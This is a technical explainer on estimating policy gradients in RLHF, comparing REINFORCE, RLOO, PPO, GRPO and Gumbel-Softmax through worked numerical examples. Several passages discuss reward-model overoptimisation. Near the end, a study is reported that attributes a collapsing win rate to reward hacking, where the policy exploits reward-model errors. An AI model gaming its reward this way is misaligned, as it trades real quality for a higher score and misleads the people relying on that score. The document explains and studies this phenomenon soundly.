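# Training policies through discrete actions against a learned reward model

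## What is being trained, and why do discrete choices block the gradient?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use it as one of several training steps that follow the initial training on large amounts of text.

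Neural networks learn by following a gradient. An algorithm works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it. This requires an unbroken chain of derivatives from the score back to the parameters. The network being trained here is a language model, which breaks the chain because it produces text by picking words from a fixed list, and a pick has no derivative. Two families of methods estimate the gradient anyway. One uses only the scores of sampled responses, and the other replaces the pick with a smooth approximation and differentiates the reward model. The choice between them affects how accurate the gradient is and how training behaves when the reward model's scores are wrong.

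### The policy and the reward model

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, a factorisation that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) writes out in full:

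π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, all earlier tokens)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained.

The reward model usually starts out as a language model too. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, r(x, y). To train it they need a rule that connects scores to comparisons, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If y_c is the response the judge chose and y_r the one the judge rejected, the loss for that pair is

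loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

When the two scores are equal, the model assigns the judge's choice a probability of 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. When the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

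This procedure does not guarantee that the scores are right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which proposes training on comparisons without a separate reward model, describes human preferences as the product of a latent reward that nobody can access. The reward model estimates this latent reward from a limited set of comparisons. The proxy reward is the score that the reward model gives, and the true reward is the quality that the score should measure.

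### The objective

Training aims to raise the proxy reward without moving the policy too far from where it began:

maximise the average over prompts of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The expectation E is taken over responses y that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

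Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. They also restate the known result that the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r / β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β gives differences in reward more weight.

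The reward model scores the whole response once and doesn't score individual tokens, so Lambert describes the response as a single action. That one score has to provide the training signal for every token.

### An exact gradient for three tokens

Suppose that a response consists of one token and that the vocabulary has only three, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the reward model is right about A and B and badly overrates C. The expected proxy reward is

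J = 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

With so few options, the gradient of J needs no estimation. Raising the logit z_i raises the token's own probability at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers the probability of each other token j at the rate p_i p_j. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − J)

which is the form in which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, state the result. A token's logit should go up if its reward is above the current average and down if it is below, in proportion to how probable the token already is. For A this gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for B 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30, and for C 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The same formula applied to the true rewards, whose average is 0.3, gives different numbers:

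| Token | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Gradient, proxy | Gradient, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

(The KL penalty does not alter the proxy column at the start of training. The policy and the reference model are then identical, the divergence is at its minimum, and its gradient is zero.)

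The exact gradient of the proxy reward pushes C up, while the gradient of the true reward would push it slightly down. This error comes from the reward model, so even a perfect gradient estimator would reproduce it.

At first, the expected true reward rises. One gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to about 0.38, 0.49 and 0.13, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.38 because A gains along with C. The result after many steps depends on β. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.38, 0.28 and 0.34, and the true reward is still 0.38. With β = 0.25, C takes 95% of the probability and the true reward drops to 0.05. This is a small example of overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a higher true reward.

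### Why nobody computes the sum for real text

The formula p_i(r_i − J) contains J, which includes the reward of every possible response. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of terms in general as K^L for L choices among K options, unless the reward function has special structure to exploit. A neural reward model has no obvious structure of that kind.

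With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a realistic size, the exact gradient for one-token responses would take 32,000 runs of the reward model per prompt, which is a lot of computation but possible. Two-token responses would take about a billion runs, and 100-token responses, roughly a paragraph each, would take around 10^450. The policy needs far less computation because a single run of the network gives the probabilities of all 32,000 next tokens. But the reward model scores finished responses, and there are far too many to list.

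So training has to work from samples: generate a few responses, score them, and estimate the gradient from what comes back.

### Where the chain rule stops

Deep learning normally gets gradients by applying the chain rule from the score back to the parameters. With a sampled output, this fails at the step where discrete tokens are chosen using the policy's probabilities. The reward still depends smoothly on the vectors that represent the tokens inside the reward model, and the policy's probabilities depend smoothly on its logits, which depend smoothly on θ.

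A sampler can draw the token by generating a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1. It returns A if u is below 0.3, B if u is between 0.3 and 0.9, and C otherwise. Raising A's logit by 0.01 changes the probabilities to about 0.3021, 0.5982 and 0.0997, so the boundaries move from 0.3 to 0.3021 and from 0.9 to 0.9003. For roughly 99.8% of the possible values of u, the sampler returns the same token as before, with the same reward. For the other values, the token switches either from B to A (a gain of 1, with probability 0.0021) or from C to B (a loss of 2, with probability 0.0003). The average reward rises by 0.0021 − 0.0006 = 0.0015, which is 0.01 times the gradient of 0.15 in the table.

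The gradient therefore comes entirely from rare switches. The chain rule misses them because it differentiates one sample at a time, and for almost every u an infinitesimal change leaves the sample as it was. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same failure with a biased coin that yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average result is p, so its derivative with respect to p is 1, but the derivative of any individual toss is almost surely 0. A smaller change in p makes a flip less likely but doesn't make the flip itself smaller, so the effect shows up in the derivative of the average but not in the derivatives of individual tosses. In a language model, the gradient is blocked in this way at every position in the text, since each sampled token also becomes part of the input for the next one.

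The expected reward is a smooth function of the logits, as the three-token calculation shows, but the path through one sampled token has no useful derivative. Rafailov and colleagues say that the RLHF objective "is not differentiable" because language is discrete. This is common shorthand, but it is misleading if taken literally.

### Bias, variance and two ways round

A gradient estimate computed from random samples can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. If g is the exact gradient and ĝ is the estimate, the bias is E[ĝ] − g, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many estimates. The variance is E[(ĝ − E[ĝ])²], which measures how widely individual estimates scatter around their average. Averaging the estimates from N independent samples divides the variance by N but does not change the bias.

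The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) explains why bias and variance both matter for training. An unbiased estimate supports guarantees that the optimisation will converge, and low variance allows larger steps and so faster training. Neither property is enough alone. For instance, differentiating through the sampled token always gives an estimate of 0, which has zero variance but is useless, with a bias of −0.15 for A, +0.30 for B and −0.15 for C. Both terms describe estimates of the proxy reward's gradient, so an unbiased estimate can still push C upwards, as the exact gradient does.

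One way around the break is to avoid differentiating the reward model. The rewards enter p_i(r_i − J) only as the numbers 1, 0 and 2, and no derivative of the reward appears. Score-function estimators, of which REINFORCE is the basic form, sample complete responses, obtain a reward for each, and use the rewards to weight the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities, which ordinary backpropagation computes. The method needs only the reward's value, so the reward could come from a neural network, a human rater or a program that checks the answer.

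The alternative is to make the token smooth. Inside a neural network, a token is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that selects one row from a table of embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent tokens). A soft token spreads that 1 over several entries, say 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C, which selects a weighted blend of their embeddings. Small changes in the logits then produce small changes in the blend, so the chain rule applies at every step. Estimators that differentiate the reward through the sampling step are called pathwise estimators, and Gumbel-Softmax is the standard way to produce soft tokens. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applies Gumbel-Softmax to RLHF by passing soft tokens both to the policy's later steps and to the reward model. Besides returning a score, the reward model must be a differentiable network whose internals the trainer can access, and it must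 share the policy's vocabulary.

Gourevitch and colleagues point out that the true gradient depends only on the reward's values at real tokens, whereas a relaxed method differentiates a continuous extension of the reward to mixtures of tokens. Two reward models can agree on every real text and still have different derivatives. A reward function can also have zero derivative at every real token while its values there differ, in which case the true gradient is not zero. This is the intuition behind a proof in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) that, for common discrete variables, no single rule for weighting the reward's derivative at the sampled value is unbiased for every differentiable reward function.

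## How do score-function methods estimate the gradient?

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE, the basic score-function method, in 1992. Developers now train language models with methods such as RLOO, PPO and GRPO, which use the same identity. These methods differ mainly in how they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate and in whether they reuse old samples.

### The log-derivative identity

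For a prompt x, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

The reward model does not change during this stage of training, so r(x, y) is a fixed number for each response and only the probabilities depend on θ. Differentiating gives

∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

This is exact, but sampling can't estimate it as it stands. An average over the policy's own responses weights each one by its probability π, and here the weight is ∇π. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇ log π, and therefore

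∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The REINFORCE estimate for one sampled response is ĝ = r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x). Its average over the policy's responses is the sum above, which equals ∇J, so the estimate is unbiased. The proof requires that the response come from the same policy whose gradient the trainer wants.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimator multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward for the whole response.

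### Subtracting a baseline

The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. This has a useful consequence:

E[ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Multiplying ∇ log π by any number b that does not depend on the sampled response also gives an average of zero. The trainer can therefore subtract b from the reward without changing the average estimate:

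ĝ = ( r(x, y) − b ) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

Here b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. The baseline may depend on the prompt or on the rewards of other, independently sampled responses. If it depends on the sampled response itself, the proof fails unless an extra term corrects the error, as in the estimators REBAR and RELAX.

The name REINFORCE is an acronym that describes this formula. Lambert gives its expansion as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the three factors are, in order, the step size, the advantage and the gradient of the log-probability.

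*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) folds the KL penalty into the reward by training on R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). This R depends on θ, so differentiating the objective produces an extra term, −β E[ ∇ log π_θ ]. That term is zero by the identity above, so the trainer can treat R as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

### The variance for token C

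In the three-token example, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 2, and the exact gradient for C's logit is 0.15. For a softmax policy, the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to z_C is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the token is C, and −0.1 otherwise. Multiplying by the reward, or by the reward minus a baseline of 0.5, gives every value that the estimate can take:

| Sampled token | Probability | Derivative of log-probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.5 |
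|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| Mean | | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Variance | | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

No single sample gives an estimate close to 0.15. Without a baseline, nine samples in ten give an estimate that is zero or slightly in the wrong direction, and the tenth gives one that is twelve times too large. The baseline roughly halves the variance without changing the mean.

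The baseline removes only about half the variance in this example because the rewards happen to lie near zero. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero point, so its rewards may lie far from zero. Adding 10 to all three rewards would leave the exact gradient at 0.15 but raise the variance without a baseline from 0.30 to 12.6. With the average reward as the baseline, the variance would stay at 0.16. Some kind of baseline is therefore nearly essential for learned rewards.

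Each parameter has its own best baseline. For C's logit it is about 1.83, which would cut the variance to 0.002, but for the logits of A and B it is just under 0.8. A language model has billions of parameters, and the average reward is a workable compromise between their best values.

### One score for many tokens

Longer responses make the problem worse. Suppose the policy generates a response by drawing T tokens independently from the same three-token distribution, with separate logits for each position, and the reward model returns only the sum of their scores. The baseline is the average total, 0.5T.

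To estimate the gradient for C's logit at the first position, REINFORCE multiplies the total advantage by the derivative of the log-probability, which is 0.9 if C was sampled and −0.1 otherwise. The later tokens' rewards are independent of the first token, so their contributions average to zero and the mean is still 0.15, but they add noise. A single token's reward has a variance of 0.45 and the derivative has a variance of 0.09, so each additional token adds 0.45 × 0.09 ≈ 0.04 to the variance of the estimate.

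| Tokens in the response | Mean | Variance | Samples needed for a standard error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | about 7 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.53 | about 23 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 4.17 | about 185 |

If the reward model scored each token separately, the trainer could credit each token with its own score and the variance would stay at 0.16. These figures are only illustrative, because real reward models don't add up token scores and real tokens aren't independent. But in real training too, a good word in a bad response gets the same negative advantage as the words that made the response bad, and only averaging over many samples distinguishes them.

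### Leave-one-out baselines

A trainer who samples several responses to the same prompt can build a baseline from them. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average reward of the other responses. With k responses y₁ to y_k and rewards R₁ to R_k, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/k) Σ_i ( R_i − b_i ) ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x), where b_i = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The estimate remains unbiased because b_i leaves out R_i and the samples are independent. The baseline and the averaging over k responses both lower its variance. With k = 2, the variance for C's logit is 0.11, compared with 0.15 for two samples without a baseline and 0.08 for two samples with the exact average as the baseline. A leave-one-out baseline is noisy when it rests on a single other response, and it becomes less noisy as k grows.

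Ahmadian and colleagues contrast RLOO with using a moving average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. RLOO requires generating more text but, unlike the moving average, accounts for some prompts earning higher rewards than others. ReMax, which *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) reviews, generates one extra response by always picking the most probable token and uses its score as the baseline. This also keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the extra response does not depend on the sampled one.

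RLOO doesn't need an extra network for its baseline. This saves memory, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes as its advantage over PPO. In its basic form, RLOO has no correction for samples from an earlier policy, so each batch is used for only one update.

### PPO: learned values, probability ratios and clipping

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, trains a value network alongside the policy. The value network is usually another copy of the language model. It takes the prompt and the tokens so far (the state, s_t) and predicts the total reward still to come, V(s_t).

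Used purely as a baseline, V(s_t) adds no bias, however poor its predictions are, because it depends only on the text before the sampled token. Bias enters when the predictions replace part of the actual outcome. PPO normally computes advantages by Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE). For language models, where trainers do not discount later rewards, the formula is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

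Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual outcome minus V(s_t). With λ = 0, only δ_t remains. Because the reward model's score arrives at the last token, with λ = 0 the advantage at every earlier token is the difference between two predictions, ignoring the KL penalty that PPO applies at each token.

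Suppose the value network predicts 0.4 before a token and 0.6 after it, and the full response scores 1. With λ = 1, the token's advantage is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which includes any luck in the rest of the response. With λ = 0, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This excludes the later luck, so the variance no longer grows with length, but the estimate is only as accurate as the value network.

PPO also reuses samples, because generating text is slow. According to Lambert, trainers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies. Importance sampling can correct this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If C's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, the old batch contains too few Cs, and a weight of 1.2 corrects for this.

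For a whole response, the exact weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. This can vary enormously: 100 tokens that have each become 5% more probable give a weight of about 130. PPO instead gives each token its own ratio:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

That keeps the variance low, but it ignores how the probability of the text around the token has changed. Reused samples therefore bias the gradient estimate, and the bias grows as the policy moves away from π_old.

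PPO limits the movement by clipping. For each token it maximises

min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Take ε = 0.2, a common setting. If C has a positive advantage and started at a probability of 0.10, its gradient becomes zero once the probability passes 0.12. If B has a negative advantage and started at 0.60, its gradient becomes zero below 0.48. Should B's probability have gone up instead, say to 0.75, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes B down. Clipping therefore switches off only those updates that have already gone far enough in the intended direction. It prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating a step, which lowers variance, and it adds bias because the missing gradients are not random. On the first step for each batch all the ratios equal 1, and clipping has no effect.

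Lambert points out that clipping can also drop rare but important tokens, whose ratios move quickly because they start from a low probability. Two newer methods change this part of PPO. CISPO keeps a gradient for every token but caps its weight, which still causes some bias. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, to match the reward model's single score.

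Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can require four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, keeps PPO's ratios and clipping but drops the value network. It samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives every token in response i the same advantage:

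Â_i = ( R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G) ) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

The loss then averages over the tokens of each response by dividing by the response's length |y_i|. The KL penalty is normally a separate term in the loss, not part of the reward.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. Suppose that a group of four samples from the three-token policy contains A, B, B and C. The methods then assign these advantages:

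| Sampled token | Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| B | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| C | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

Subtracting the group mean lowers the variance. The mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule for baselines, but this only scales the average estimate to (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, leaving its direction correct. Lambert shows that multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the RLOO advantage, and the two advantages in the table differ by this factor, 4/3. A slightly larger step size has the same effect as this rescaling.

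Dividing by the standard deviation is more serious. Within one group it only rescales the advantages, but the divisor differs between prompts, so it changes how much each prompt counts. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy have nearly uniform rewards, and the resulting small standard deviation gives them more weight.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact expression for the bias when rewards are 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the unbiased gradient increases p. In large groups, GRPO's gradient increases 2 arcsin √p instead, which multiplies the prompt's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, 3.3 at 10% and 10 at 1%. The formula does not carry over directly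 to learned rewards, which are continuous, but prompts whose responses all score about the same still gain weight. Those small differences in score may be only reward-model error.

Dividing by length distorts the gradient in a different way. If two bad responses each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 400, each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short response and only −0.0025 in the long one. The probability of a longer response therefore changes more slowly, whether the response is good or bad. Liu and colleagues argue that this partly explains why responses, especially wrong ones, keep getting longer during GRPO training. They found the same division in every open-source PPO implementation they examined, although PPO's formal objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length.

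Lambert objects that removing the standard deviation gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two samples succeed, and that the policy may learn the most from these prompts. An intermediate option is to normalise over the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does according to *Token Buncher* (2025). All prompts then share one divisor, so their relative weights do not change.

The published Dr. GRPO also omits the KL penalty, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists as a third source of bias that the method removes. Liu and colleagues explain that they omitted it because they trained on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, which stays accurate however far the policy moves. A learned reward model may become less accurate as the policy moves, so anyone who adopts Dr. GRPO for RLHF has to decide separately whether to include the penalty.

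### Does variance matter for a pretrained model?

PPO's designers worked on problems such as games and simulated robots, where a policy starts from random parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF is different because it starts from a pretrained and fine-tuned model. Such a model has a huge vocabulary but already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so large, erratic updates are much less likely. Reports that REINFORCE fails on language came from models with random or weak starting points.

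The mathematics partly supports this. For a softmax policy, the derivatives of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to all the logits have a total variance of 1 − Σ p_i². In the three-token example, that is 0.54. If one token has a probability of 98% and two others have 1% each, it is 0.04, so a position where the model is nearly certain contributes little noise. However, it also contributes little signal, and the positions where the model is undecided remain as noisy as before.

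Their experiments, from early 2024, used Pythia and Llama models with up to about 7 billion parameters and two datasets, one of summaries and one of helpful and harmless dialogue. For PPO on the dialogue data, reward was highest at λ = 1, which has the most variance and the least bias, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected fewer than 5% of the terms on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. A plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO also outperformed PPO throughout.

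The comparison helped restore confidence in simple methods, but it has limits. The λ test measured the reward model's own score, so it shows which setting raises the proxy reward fastest, not which one produces better text. Clipping also rarely matters when the policy changes slowly between batches, as it did here, but it may matter more for trainers who reuse samples heavily.

Recent work on learned rewards often uses a method close to REINFORCE under a newer name. For example, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train with Dr. GRPO and make only one update per batch. They note that this reduces to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline, because the probability ratios are all 1 and clipping has no effect.

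*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compares Dr. GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The policy and the reward model were both Pythia models with 1 billion parameters, and the task was summarising Reddit posts. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones. Dr. GRPO's win rate reached 55.8% during training but had fallen to 21.0% by the end. DPO's win rate was 52.3% at its best and 49.2% at the end.

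Variance probably does not explain such a fall, because the same estimator produced the earlier rise. Ono and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. With a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a different judge, Dr. GRPO finished at 87.3%, compared with 46.4% for the model before reinforcement learning, but that result comes from a single run.

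## How does Gumbel-Softmax pass a gradient through a discrete choice?

Gumbel-Softmax rewrites the sampling step so that all its randomness comes from noise that does not depend on the policy. A token is then chosen by taking the largest of several numbers, and a smooth function can replace that operation. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced the method independently. "Concrete", a contraction of "continuous" and "discrete", is another name for the same distribution.

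### The Gumbel-max trick

A Gumbel random number is g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that g is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). To draw a token, the sampler generates one Gumbel number for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the largest sum:

x_i = log p_i + g_i

This procedure picks token k with probability exactly p_k. The proof, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, give in full, is short. The probability that x_i lies below some value m is exp(−p_i e^(−m)). Differentiating this for token k gives the density of x_k at m, which is p_k e^(−m) exp(−p_k e^(−m)). Token k wins with the value m if x_k equals m and every other sum lies below m. Multiplying these terms and integrating over all m gives

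P(k wins) = ∫ p_k e^(−m) exp(−p_k e^(−m)) Π_{i≠k} exp(−p_i e^(−m)) dm = p_k ∫ e^(−m) exp(−e^(−m)) dm = p_k

The exponents combine into a single e^(−m) because the probabilities add up to 1. The last integral equals 1 because its integrand is the density of one Gumbel number. The policy's raw logits can replace the log-probabilities because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

This method samples tokens with the same frequencies as any other correct sampler. Its advantage is that the logits enter through addition, and only the final step, picking the largest sum, blocks the gradient.

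### From a maximum to a softmax

Gumbel-Softmax replaces the pick with a softmax at temperature τ:

w_i = exp(x_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_j / τ)

The weights w are positive and add up to 1, so they form a soft token. This soft token approaches the one-hot vector of the winning token as τ approaches 0, and an even mixture of all tokens as τ grows. The softmax preserves order, so at every temperature the largest weight falls on token k with probability p_k.

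(This is not the temperature that users of language models can set. That one divides the logits before the sampler adds noise, and it changes how often each token wins. Here τ divides the logits and the noise together, so it changes only how sharply the winner stands out.)

The derivative follows from the chain rule. Raising x_j raises the weight of token j at the rate w_j(1 − w_j)/τ and lowers the weight of each other token i at the rate w_i w_j/τ. Let v_i be the reward's slope with respect to the weight w_i, which ordinary backpropagation through the reward model supplies. Since the noise does not depend on the logits, the derivative with respect to the logit z_j is the same as with respect to x_j:

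∂r/∂z_j = (1/τ) w_j ( v_j − Σ_i w_i v_i )

This has the same form as the exact gradient p_j(r_j − J), with the random weights in place of the probabilities, slopes in place of rewards, and an extra factor of 1/τ. It uses more information than REINFORCE, which gets one number from each sample, because v has an entry for every token, including those not chosen. In effect, the reward model estimates how the score would have changed with a different token.

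A softmax of the logits alone would also be smooth, but without noise the three-token policy would always send the reward model the same blend of 30% A, 60% B and 10% C, which resembles no real text. With noise and a low temperature, most soft tokens are close to a single token, and that token varies from draw to draw.

### One draw at two temperatures

Suppose the three-token policy, again with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, draws noise of 0.2, −0.5 and 1.5. Suppose also that the reward model scores mixtures linearly, so the score is w_A + 2w_C and the slopes v are 1, 0 and 2 everywhere.

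| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.20 | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.20 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Sum | −1.00 | −1.01 | −0.80 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Gradient at τ = 1 | −0.02 | −0.33 | 0.35 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Gradient at τ = 0.1 | −0.74 | −1.68 | 2.42 |

C has the largest weight at both temperatures. At τ = 1, the soft token is nearly an even blend with a score of 1.07, and the gradient for C's logit is 0.38 × (2 − 1.07) = 0.35. At τ = 0.1, the soft token is mostly C. Its score of 1.70 is closer to C's real reward of 2, but the gradient for C's logit is seven times as large because the factor 1/τ is now 10.

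Lowering the temperature further eventually shrinks this gradient. At τ = 0.01 the gradient for this draw is less than a millionth, because the weight of C is almost exactly 1 and the softmax is flat there. At the same temperature, draws in which the two largest sums are almost equal would give gradients in the tens.

### Bias and variance over many draws

Integrating over all possible noise shows what these single draws add up to. The small-τ variances in this table are approximate:

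| Estimator | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Variance for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| REINFORCE, baseline 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | about 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, τ = 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | about 4.5 |

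At τ = 1, the estimate has a tenth of the variance of REINFORCE with a baseline, but it is biased because the average soft token is more even than the policy's probabilities. Maddison and colleagues explain that the estimate is unbiased for the relaxed objective, in which the reward model scores soft tokens, but biased for the discrete one. In this example, the exact gradient raises the logits of A and C equally, while the relaxed gradient raises C's almost twice as fast. C happens to be the token that the reward model overrates. Other probabilities and rewards would distort the gradient differently.

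Near-ties explain why the variance rises as τ falls. At a low temperature, a draw gives a noticeable gradient only if the two largest sums are within a few multiples of τ of each other. This happens with probability roughly proportional to τ, and the gradient then scales as 1/τ, so the average stays about the same. The average of the squares, however, is proportional to τ × 1/τ² = 1/τ. For C's logit, the variance is about 0.045/τ when τ is small. In these near-ties, a small change in the logits would switch the token, and the exact gradient comes entirely from such switches.

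Nel states as a proposition that Gumbel-Softmax never has more variance than REINFORCE, but only sketches a proof. The last two rows of the table show that this isn't true in general. The lower variance depends on keeping the temperature moderate, which means accepting some bias.

Long responses strengthen the case for Gumbel-Softmax. In the earlier example of a 100-token response with independent tokens, REINFORCE's gradient for C's logit at the first position had a variance of 4.17. The pathwise gradient at that position depends only on the slope of the reward with respect to that token, so at τ = 1 its variance stays at 0.016. In a real language model, early tokens affect later ones, so the gradient at one position also depends on the tokens that follow.

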